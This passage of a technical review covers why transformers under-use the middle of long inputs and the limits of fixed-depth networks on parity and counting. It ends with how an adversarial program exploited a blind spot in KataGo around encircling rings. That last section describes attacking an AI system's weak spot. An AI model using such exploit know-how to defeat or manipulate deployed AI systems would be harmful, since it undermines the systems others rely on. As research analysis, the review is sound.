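An example with four tokens shows how the architecture alone can favour the two ends of a text. In this example, every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. A network with random weights behaves roughly this way because its queries and keys are not yet related.

After one layer, the fourth position contains a quarter of each token, so there is no bias. In the second layer, it averages the four vectors that the first layer produced. Token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its share at the last position is therefore

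$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) = 0.521.$$

Token 4 appears only in the fourth vector, so its share is a quarter of a quarter, or 0.063. Early tokens get larger shares because they reach the last position directly and also through every position in between.

Residual connections help the last token, because they carry its own signal past each layer. Suppose each layer keeps half of a position's vector and takes the other half from attention. The shares at the last position become:

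| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Two layers, half residual | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| Ten layers, half residual | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

With two layers and residual connections, the shares form a U. By ten layers the U is gone, because the last token loses part of its share in every layer while the first token keeps gaining. Whether the architecture produces a U therefore depends on the number of layers and on how much of the signal bypasses attention in each one.

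Chowdhury gives the general formula. After $H$ layers of even attention without residual connections, token $j$ has the following share at the last of $L$ positions:

$$s_H(j) = \binom{L-1}{j-1}\sum_{k=0}^{L-j} \frac{(-1)^k}{(j+k)^H}\binom{L-j}{k}.$$

For token 3 of 4 and two layers, this is $3\left(\tfrac19 - \tfrac1{16}\right) = 0.146$, as in the table. With residual connections, a signal on its way through the network goes through attention in some layers, say $r$ of them, and past it in the rest. If $\alpha$ is the weight on attention, the share becomes a weighted sum over all possible values of $r$:

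$$\sum_{r=0}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,s_r(j).$$

For long texts, it is easier to describe a token by its relative position $x = j/L$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The shares then approach a smooth curve plus a spike:

$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln\frac1x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

The first term is the signal that bypasses attention in every layer, and it sits entirely on the last token. The remaining terms grow towards the start of the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a network of four layers, the shares are approximately:

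| Network | 100th token | 500th token | 900th token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.20% | 0.006% | 0.00002% | almost 0 |
| Half residual | 0.19% | 0.057% | 0.029% | 6.3% |

In the second row, the lowest point is just before the last token, not in the middle. The formula gives a U-shaped curve with a long left arm and a right arm one token wide, as Herasimchyk and colleagues also point out. This doesn't fully explain the results of Liu and colleagues, whose models did well when the answer was in the last passage, which can be up to 100 tokens long and comes before the question.

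### Networks that have never been trained

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with 24 layers, after setting its weights to random values. For each of 2,048 input positions, the test measured how much a tiny change to the token's embedding would change the output at the last position. Plotted by position, these effects formed a lopsided U. The formula's ranking of the positions almost exactly matched the measured ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Two sizes of GPT-2, which has a different positional encoding, also had U-shaped curves before training.

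Removing the rotary encoding from the untrained Qwen2 left the curve almost unchanged, again with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is because the queries and keys in an untrained network point in random directions, which stay random when the encoding rotates them. The encoding therefore can't make nearby tokens score higher until training has given queries and keys some structure. This proves that an influence U-shape doesn't require rotary encoding, but the encoding could still be harmful in a trained model. Chowdhury therefore goes too far in concluding that people trying to flatten the decay of positional encodings misunderstand the problem.

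The U-shape remained after pretraining. Averaged over 200 texts, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. Training also spread the spike at the end over the last 10 to 15% of the text and added new spikes elsewhere, neither of which the formula predicts. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the new spikes fell on the joins, so the model had learned to respond to changes in content.

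To see how this develops, Chowdhury trained a fresh copy for 100 steps. Spikes appeared within about 50 steps, but the low region never rose. The run covered only about 200,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about training at full scale. Chowdhury suggests that the low region persists because the signal for learning to use a position is weakened by the same factor as the position's influence. That argument is incomplete, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The next-token loss also has a term for every position, so a token in the middle of the context for one prediction is the most recent token for another.

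Sensitivity to the input does not determine retrieval accuracy. A model can find the answer in a region where the average token has little effect on the output, provided that its attention singles out the right token, and a token with a large effect need not carry the answer. In Liu and colleagues' identifier test with 300 pairs, for example, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window scored 45.6% at its worst position. When the prompt gave the identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model answered every question correctly. Its layers, mask and weights were the same, so the architecture had not made the middle unreachable. Giving the identifier first allowed the model's representations of the pairs to depend on it, which the causal mask prevents when the identifier comes only at the end.

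This fix hardly changed the pattern for questions about passages, so the question's late position can't fully explain the pattern there. Chowdhury claims that training has to start from this bias, not that the bias is insurmountable. The paper's strongest wording, which describes the middle as a dead zone that shrinks with the factorial of the depth, needs some care. For 24 layers that factor would be about $4 \times 10^{-23}$, but it applies to attention without residual connections. In the real untrained network, the lowest influence was still about a hundredth of the highest.

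### From the first token alone to both ends

The mask's part in this was known earlier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a deep network of causal attention without residual connections, all influence eventually collapses onto the first token. They did not need to assume even attention. Softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, never produces an exact zero, so each layer draws at least a small share $\varepsilon$ from every position it may use. The first position can use only itself and therefore never passes its share on. After $t$ layers, the share of a later token $j$ is at most

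$$C\left(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\right)^t,$$

where $C$ is a constant, and this shrinks towards zero as layers are added.

Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy, in small networks trained from scratch. Each input contained eight labelled items followed by a new item, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched it. Although the match appeared at every position equally often in the training data, the networks favoured earlier positions, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. This is better evidence that the architecture can affect retrieval than any measurement of influence, though the task is artificial and the networks are far simpler than a language model.

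Pretrained language models don't collapse onto the first token, so attention alone can't account for their behaviour. Adding residual connections at a fixed strength doesn't solve this, as the ten-layer example shows. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each layer of a trained model relies on attention. If $X_{t-1}$ is the set of vectors that enters layer $t$, $U_t$ is what attention adds and $X_t$ is their sum, the weight on attention is

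$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t\rVert + \lVert U_t\rVert - \lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\lVert X_t\rVert}.$$

They combined these weights with each model's mask and positional encoding to predict how influence is distributed, then compared the prediction with the measured distribution. The error is the average distance influence would have to move for the two to match, as a share of the text's length.

| Model | Attention only | Half residual | Measured weights |
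|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT-30B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Average over 30 combinations of model and text collection | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

A fixed half weight does almost as badly as no residual connections, because these models have at least 28 layers. A second measure of influence, which blanks out one token at a time and records the change in the output, gave much the same ranking of the three methods.

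Chowdhury objects that this argument is partly circular, since weights measured in trained models can't be used to separate the effects of the architecture from those of training. This is a reasonable objection for the models with rotary encoding, where the prediction also uses the trained network's average attention, but a weaker one for Falcon and MPT, which use ALiBi. ALiBi's distance penalties are fixed, so Herasimchyk and colleagues could remove everything that depends on the content of the text, leaving only the mask, the penalties and the measured weights. The errors for two of these models were the smallest in the table.

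They also scaled the output of attention in every layer of six models to 0.8 or 1.2 times its normal size. Before measuring the effect, they predicted that stronger attention would shift influence towards the start of the text and weaker attention would shift it towards the end. All 24 changes in influence at the two ends went in the predicted direction, though four were too small to rule out chance, and most were smaller than predicted. This is the closest these studies come to changing one part of a trained model while holding the rest fixed.

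None of this makes a U-shape inevitable. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that meets their assumptions about the mask and attention, but in which the middle token has about 84% of the influence. Like Chowdhury, they leave the link between influence and retrieval to future work.

### Distance decay in positional encodings

The derivation from even attention makes the right arm of the curve too narrow. A common rival explanation is that models favour recent text because their positional encodings weaken attention with distance, and this could widen the arm.

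Rotary encoding does this gradually. It turns the query at position $i$ by the angle $i\theta$ and the key at position $j$ by $j\theta$. If the two vectors pointed the same way before the turn, their score becomes

$$\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\left((i-j)\theta\right).$$

Real models split each vector into many pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at its own speed. For a slow pair with $\theta = 1/10{,}000$, the score falls by 0.5% at a distance of 1,000 tokens and by 46% at 10,000. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models rely mostly on the slow pairs. ALiBi's penalty grows in proportion to distance, so it usually affects nearby text much more than the slow pairs do.

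Distance decay on its own doesn't produce a U-shape either. In a single layer it favours the nearest tokens, but over several layers it competes with the growing number of indirect routes from earlier ones. For ALiBi with a penalty of $m$ per token, Wu and colleagues calculate that influence after $t$ layers of attention peaks about

$$\frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

tokens back. With a penalty of 0.1, the peak is roughly 114 tokens back after 12 layers and 228 after 24. In a long text, that would favour a region somewhere before the end, with less on either side of it. Residual connections raise the last tokens again, and Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that an encoding which favours recent tokens shifts the whole distribution towards the end.

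The explanations from wiring and from positional encoding are compatible, because distance decay helps spread the last token's advantage over the text just before it. Layer normalisation may contribute too. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found in a simplified model that it also favours recent tokens.

### Attention sinks

Another rival explanation is that trained models often give the first few tokens very high attention weights whatever those tokens mean, a pattern known as an attention sink. The weights in each layer must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to a given part of the network. According to Chowdhury, a common view is that models learn to put the excess on the first token.

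Wu and colleagues argue that the mask makes the first token a natural sink because it is the only token every position can attend to. They cite experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025) that support this. When each position could attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, the sink still appeared at the first token of the whole text, not at the first token of each window. When the opening tokens could all attend to each other and every later position could attend to them, each opening token became a sink. Replacing softmax with a function that can produce exact zeros weakened the sinks.

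In the untrained network, each position spreads its attention evenly over every position it can use, so no single layer has a sink. The first token gains its advantage only when the routes through many layers are added up. The untrained U-shape therefore doesn't prove Chowdhury's stronger claim that geometry forces sinks to form. The wiring may explain where sinks form, but training produces their extreme weights.

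A sink on the first token also does little to help a model find an answer near the start. In Liu and colleagues' test, the prompt opened with an instruction, so the first token was never part of the answer. That token can therefore strongly influence a model that makes poor use of the first documents. This may help explain why models in *HELMET* often did worse with facts at the start than in the middle.

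### Where answers stand in the training text

Training text may also teach a model to rely most on the beginning and end of its input. People often put the topic of a document first, and the next word usually depends most on the words just before it. If the answer to a question is rarely in the middle of a long training text, training does little to teach the model to use information there.

Wu and colleagues varied this directly in their small networks. In one experiment, the matching item was first in half of the training examples and last in the other half. Networks with a positional encoding then developed a U-shape in retrieval accuracy. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour only the first position, even though the matching item was last just as often. There was no U-shape when the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, or when the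 data favoured positions in the other ways they tried.

This is the most direct evidence that data coverage contributes to the dip. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the same architecture produced a U-shape with one set of training data and not with others. However, the networks in this experiment had only two layers, and the effect of architecture grows with depth. The experiment shows how data can cause a dip in retrieval, but it doesn't measure how much of the dip in a large model comes from data.

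The Llama-2 results suggest a similar conclusion. All three model sizes have a causal mask and residual connections, but the smallest showed no advantage for the start of the input. Something other than these shared features, whether depth, width or what the larger models learned, must determine whether early text becomes easier to use.

### Correcting attention, wiring or data

If a model under-uses the middle because of how it distributes attention, correcting the attention should help without retraining. Chowdhury reports that Hsieh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Found in the Middle*. They found that attention has a U-shaped component that depends on position rather than content. Subtracting this component, which they call calibration, significantly improved the use of information in the middle. That information must therefore have been available to the model, much like the visual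 details that image encoders keep and language models ignore. Calibration works equally well whether the positional component comes from architecture or from training, so its success doesn't show which is the source.

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) examines the same bias inside the network. Models had to find one pair in a list of 50, and their attention weights followed the same pattern as their errors. The study also found that some entries in the models' internal vectors rise or fall steadily with a token's position and help produce the biased attention. The proposed remedy rescales one of these entries.

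Another option is to change the attention mechanism. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) attributes the problem to the many indirect routes between other positions that pass through middle tokens. Relaying other tokens' information may blur their own, a problem related to the way long inputs can become hard to tell apart at the last position. Lee and Clark modify attention to give less weight to an earlier token if the position just before the current one already resembles that token. They report better retrieval without adding parameters to the model. However, the blurring is only suggested by an upper bound on influence, and the better retrieval could have other causes.

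The most useful remedy for separating the effects of architecture from those of training data is one that leaves the architecture unchanged. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* starts from the hypothesis that training on long texts gives a model too little reason to treat every position as important. The researchers generated questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions depended on a detail in a segment of about 128 tokens anywhere in the text, and others required combining two or more segments. They trained Mistral-7B on these questions, and the resulting model, FILM-7B, largely overcame its difficulty using information in the middle of the text in tests on documents, code and structured data.

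Mistral-7B kept its causal mask and residual connections. These may make the middle harder to learn to use, but they did not prevent a fairly small model from learning to use it once the training data rewarded doing so. Lack of practice therefore looks like the more important cause of poor retrieval from the middle. The derivation doesn't apply to Go networks, since they normally lack the causal mask. The FILM-7B result is more relevant because suitable examples corrected a failure that the architecture had favoured from the start.

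It is unclear what such training changes inside the model. It could raise the influence of the middle in general, or it could leave the average curve unchanged and teach the model to pick out the right token when a question requires it. Chowdhury proposes testing whether training aimed at the middle can close the gap in influence. Measuring influence in Mistral-7B and FILM-7B on the same texts would be a direct way to start.

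## What a network of fixed depth cannot compute or can hardly learn

FILM-7B could learn to use the middle of a text because its architecture allowed weights that do so. For some tasks, an architecture might not allow any weights that work, and the reason usually suspected is its fixed depth. A model with 48 layers passes its input through 48 layers whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer text has more positions to update, but each layer updates them all at once, so the number of sequential steps stays the same. A recurrent network, an older design that reads a text token by token and keeps a running state, takes at least one step per token.

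Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and the input lists 1,000 swaps of cups. Following the ball one swap at a time takes 1,000 steps. A faster method merges neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A network with 48 layers might have room for ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed, so for every network some lists are too long for this method. Whether a cleverer method could avoid the problem is a question for circuit complexity, the theory of what networks of simple logic gates can compute.

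### What the circuit results prove

A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) $k$ of its inputs are ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that circuits of such gates can compute anything that a transformer computes in one forward pass. The circuits grow at most polynomially with the length of the input, and their depth stays constant. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. In outline, each operation in a transformer layer, such as adding up many numbers, needs only a fixed number of gate layers, so a fixed number of transformer layers needs only a fixed depth of gates.

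The proof assumes that every number inside the network has a length in bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. A number of this length can store a position in the text but is far too short to encode the whole text. (Other proofs show that transformers with unlimited precision are as powerful as any computer.) The proof also assumes that the small network in each layer can be computed with little memory, and that the model answers at once, without rereading its own output.

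Under these assumptions, a transformer can't solve every system of linear equations exactly, or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar generates the sentence. This also depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The claim about the five cups depends on a similar conjecture about a smaller class. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), published four years later, essentially all known results still tend to place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

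The results also apply to inputs above some unspecified length. If merging two swaps takes two layers, 48 layers could in principle handle a list of $2^{24}$ swaps, about 17 million. Boman cites work by Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2023) in which transformers learned shallow shortcuts of this general kind for tasks that appear to require strictly step-by-step computation.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. That would include Go networks, which also process their input through a fixed number of layers.

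### Parity and the size of one symbol

The circuit limit does not rule out computing parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. For a string of five symbols, threshold gates can check whether the number of ones is exactly 1, 3 or 5, and a final gate can check whether any of these holds. Longer strings need more gates, but the depth stays the same.

A transformer has trouble with parity because attention averages. If a position attends evenly to $n$ symbols, changing one of them moves the average by $1/n$. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so its values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. Float16 keeps eleven, so its values in that range are 0.00049 apart.

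| Length of string | Change from one symbol | In bfloat16 steps | In float16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.026 | 0.2 |

At 100 symbols, neighbouring counts have different values in both formats. At 10,000, about 39 consecutive counts share one bfloat16 value. Exact counting may still be possible at that length, because a network can spread a count over several entries of a vector, and software often adds numbers at higher precision before rounding.

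Even if attention computes the average exactly, the small network after it must output "odd" at $1/n$, "even" at $2/n$, "odd" at $3/n$ and so on. If the two answers are $+1$ and $-1$, the output must change by 2 over a distance of $1/n$, which is a slope of 200 for 100 symbols and 20,000 for 10,000. With a slope this steep, a very slightly uneven attention pattern produces the wrong answer.

### Hahn's limit

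*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs about parity. One concerns hard attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn fixes a small share of the symbols so that the heads in the first layer attend to them. Each vector in that layer then depends on only a few of the unfixed symbols, so the layer can be treated as part of the input. After this is repeated for every layer, the output depends on a limited number of unfixed symbols, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed symbol changes the parity but not the output.

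Actual transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. Hahn proves that in such models, changing any one symbol except the last moves the final vector by at most a constant times $1/n$. As the input grows, the model's predictions after an even and an odd number of ones therefore become more alike, and its loss approaches that of guessing. This limits the model's confidence but does not rule out perfect accuracy, since a model that always gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability would still be right every time. Hahn explains that ruling out perfect accuracy on a related task, evaluating logical formulas, would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

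The constant depends on the weights, and the proof leaves out layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so it magnifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), Chiang and Cholak (2022) used this effect to construct a transformer that computes parity, but could not find such a solution by training.

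### Why training misses the solution

Hahn and Rofin explain the gap through average sensitivity, the number of symbols in a typical string whose flip would change the answer. The values for three tasks are approximately:

| Task | 100 symbols | 10,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | 100 | 10,000 |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | 8 | 80 |
| Is the first symbol a one? | 1 | 1 |

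A sensitive function needs large weights or strong magnification. If $s_n$ is the average sensitivity, $B(x)$ the magnification by layer normalisation on input $x$, $H$ the number of attention heads, and $C$ a quantity that grows with the weights, then

$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[B(x)^2\right] \;\ge\; \frac{s_n}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

For parity, the first term on the right grows about sevenfold between 100 and 10,000 symbols. For the other two tasks it shrinks.

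Strong magnification makes a network brittle because it also magnifies errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, an arbitrarily small random change to its weights makes it fail on long enough strings. The expected squared change in its output approaches at least 1, the same as if the correct answers, $+1$ and $-1$, were replaced with a constant zero. The solution lies in a narrow minimum of the loss, which is hard to detect from the surrounding weights. The same result explains why a network that has learned parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones, since even the slightest deviation from the exact solution matters once the string is long enough.

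Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, ten times for each task and length. For parity, the pit narrowed steadily as the strings got longer, while for the less sensitive tasks it was far wider and hardly changed. With 25 symbols, the loss on parity fell suddenly, just as the network entered a steep region. So training can find the solution at that length, though the averages cover only the 39 runs that succeeded.

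In another experiment, they trained networks on part of the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary symbols, labelled by a random rule. On the remaining strings, the networks' answers followed a less sensitive rule than the true one. This bias probably helps with ordinary text, where changing one word seldom reverses the meaning, and hurts on tasks where every symbol affects the answer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the explanation by linking the difficulty to the curvature of the oscillating function that the small network has to approximate.

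Hahn and Rofin's theorems apply to very long inputs and to networks without a causal mask. They describe the loss landscape rather than the path that training takes through it, so they help explain why training fails but do not prove that it must.

### Long inputs that become nearly the same

A language model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that this vector can become almost identical for two different inputs, an effect they call representational collapse. One example is a pair of sequences that are the same except that the second repeats the last token once more. If information about position fades with distance, the difference between their final vectors shrinks towards zero as the sequences get longer. Once the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model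 must respond to both sequences in the same way.

Counting a row of ones is an especially bad case. The average of 50 identical vectors equals the average of 51, so only position, or a marker at the start of the text, can separate the two rows. In Google's open model Gemma 7B, the difference between the representations of two such rows came close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this, as did adding a comma after every third digit when the model had to copy a row of ones. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it faster should make the rows indistinguishable at shorter lengths.

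Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, then a leading model. Asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, and a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one helped a lot. The hint did not reveal the digit, so the model could still access the zero in its input, and the failure looks less like a strict loss of information than the theorem might suggest. When counting long rows, Gemini often answered "100" regardless of the true number.

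### When transformers can count

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked how a model could count the occurrences of a given token. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own dimension, and one layer is enough to count at any sequence length. Attending equally to every token in "a a b c" gives shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ for a, b and c, and multiplying these by the sequence length gives the counts.

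Real vocabularies are too large for every token to have a vector that doesn't overlap with the others, and the overlaps add errors to the counts. Solar Open 2, for example, has 48 times as many tokens in its vocabulary as entries in each embedding vector. The model could instead attend only to copies of the token it is counting. With $c$ copies, each gets a weight of $1/c$, which the small network has to convert back into $c$. Large counts are harder to tell apart, because 99 and 100 copies give weights of 0.0101 and 0.0100, while one and two copies give 1 and 0.5. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width this conversion requires grows in proportion to the length of the input.

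They also give a general bound for deeper networks. With many tokens in few dimensions, two of their vectors must lie close together, and a network of limited steepness can't treat them very differently. For a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, $d$ entries and embeddings no longer than $R$, some sequence of $N+1$ tokens produces a counting error of at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{A\,R}{m^{1/d}-1},$$

where $A$ is the most by which the network can amplify a difference. For Solar Open 2's dimensions, $m^{1/d}-1$ is about 0.003. If each of the 48 layers can double a difference, $A$ is $2^{48}$, and with $R=1$ the bound stays below zero until the input exceeds $10^{17}$ tokens. It identifies a real source of difficulty but sets no practical limit for a model of that size.

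Yehudai and colleagues found the predicted trouble in small networks, which they trained with 16 to 64 entries and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Error rose with the vocabulary until the networks did no better than guessing the average count, and extra layers only delayed this. But the error measure exaggerates the decline because it divides by the expected count. With 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 512, that count is about 0.1, so an error of 0.1 registers as 100%. Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed as soon as the test sequences were longer.

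When pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion weights had to answer immediately, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse on longer sequences. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training contained more code, mathematics or synthetic logic, did far better but also declined. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to the architecture rather than poor data. Their comparison can't establish this, because training clearly made a large difference, and different training might have reduced the decline further.

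### What written steps add

A chain of thought lets the model compute in more sequential steps. To find the parity of 1011, it can write the parity so far after each symbol: odd, odd, even, odd. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one more symbol, so no single forward pass has to compute a sensitive function. Hahn and Rofin trained a network this way and found that the loss minimum stayed wide even at lengths of around 300. Written steps make parity easier to learn, although a single pass could express it without them.

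They also extend what a model can express. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with $T$ written steps a transformer can carry out any circuit of $T$ gates, even at constant precision, if its embedding grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different numbers of steps add:

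| Steps for input length $n$ | For $n$ = 10,000 | What the model can express |
|---|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | 13 | Little more than without steps; still not whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| About $n$ | 10,000 | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, such as parity or the five cups |
| About $n^2$ | 100 million | Whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

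The limit in the first row depends on unproved conjectures. The positive results assume slightly modified layer normalisation and idealised attention, and some also assume a mask that hides each position from itself. The step counts in the table are sufficient but not always necessary.

A transformer can also add steps without generating text. A looped transformer does this by running its layers repeatedly on its own internal vectors. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work shows that such a model can reproduce any deterministic chain-of-thought computation using as many loops as the chain has steps.

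Trained models often do worse than these theorems allow, partly because errors accumulate. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps almost never. Gemini 1.5's counting got worse with length even when it wrote out steps. Gemma 2 lost its place in the list, inserted tokens that were not there, or wrote that it had run code.

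Reasoning models from 2025 do better on some tasks that need many small steps. Hou and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped far more on Gomoku boards than on ciphers, but their tests varied the amount of reasoning more than the length of the problem. The tests therefore don't show at what length problems would become too hard for the largest systems of 2026, which can also run code.

### Failures that the theorems do not explain

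None of these limits explains why a model miscounts the letters in a ten-letter word. In an even average over ten symbols, one letter changes the result by 0.1, or about 26 bfloat16 steps. An embedding has far more than 26 entries, so each letter of the alphabet could have its own entry. A model that reads whole tokens could instead use a table of each token's letter counts. Boman makes the general point that such a failure does not by itself show that the architecture cannot do the task.

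Finding a fact in the middle of a long text also doesn't require a deeper network as the text grows. Yehudai and colleagues note that a transformer of fixed size can find a matching token at any length, because a single attention head can pick it out. Hahn's proofs of transformers' limits also cover matching brackets nested to any depth, but Boman cites a construction by Yao and colleagues (2021) that handles nesting up to a fixed depth, which is all that ordinary sentences require. Reversing "A is B" doesn't take a long computation either, since models can do it correctly when the sentence is in the prompt.

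## The Go blind spot: network design or self-play data

The most detailed explanation of the Go programs' blind spot also involves counting. The programs seem to miscount the free points around a group of stones.

### Liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid's lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A single stone in open space has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

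A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can never fill both at once. If two opposing groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, each player tries to fill the other's liberties first, and the group with more liberties usually survives. A player who overestimates a group's liberties may therefore neglect it until it is too late to save it.

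### How the attack works

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its network takes a board position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A tree search uses both estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The network learns from self-play games to predict which moves the search chose and which side won.

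In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and faced early versions of KataGo before later ones. The first adversary beat KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too soon. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training, and this time the adversary found the attack on rings.

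The adversary builds a group, which KataGo gradually surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary encloses the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could often save the ring, for example by capturing part of the group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

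KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary when it searched with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues consider it much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million, though these figures come from only 50 games each. More search can't fully compensate because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and human amateurs beat it.

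Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. In a discussion with KataGo's creator, David Wu, Wang's team pointed out that scoring 3.5% against the top-ranked human would put a player in about the world's top 250. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it could hardly win this often without exploiting a flaw. It was also at a disadvantage, because its search predicted both programs' replies as if they were KataGo's. Wu manually tested both programs and a third, MiniGo, on selected positions, and all three badly misjudged rings.

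People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server over 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others have used ring attacks to beat FineArt and Sai, so other strong programs share the weakness.

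### Counting around a ring

Wu, posting on forums as polytope and lightvector, has proposed an explanation that combines the network's design with its training data. KataGo's network was convolutional at the time, so in each layer every point combined information from itself and its immediate neighbours. Information about a liberty at one end of a long group therefore had to travel from stone to stone, and the network had to learn each step separately because its layers didn't share weights.

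Under these conditions, a simple way to count liberties is for each stone to pass on a running total. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and touches one liberty itself, it passes a count of four to the west. Counts travel in the other direction at the same time. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, writing as lightvector, compares this to walking along the group in every direction and counting liberties or eyes until the group ends. A group that forms a ring has no end, so the count continues and includes the same liberties again.

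A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Number the stones around the ring, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. In each layer $t$, every stone adds its own liberties to the counts that its two neighbours held one layer earlier:

$$a_i(t) = \ell_i + a_{i-1}(t-1), \qquad b_i(t) = \ell_i + b_{i+1}(t-1).$$

All counts start at zero. The stone's estimate for the whole group is $a_i(t) + b_i(t) - \ell_i$, since both counts include its own liberties.

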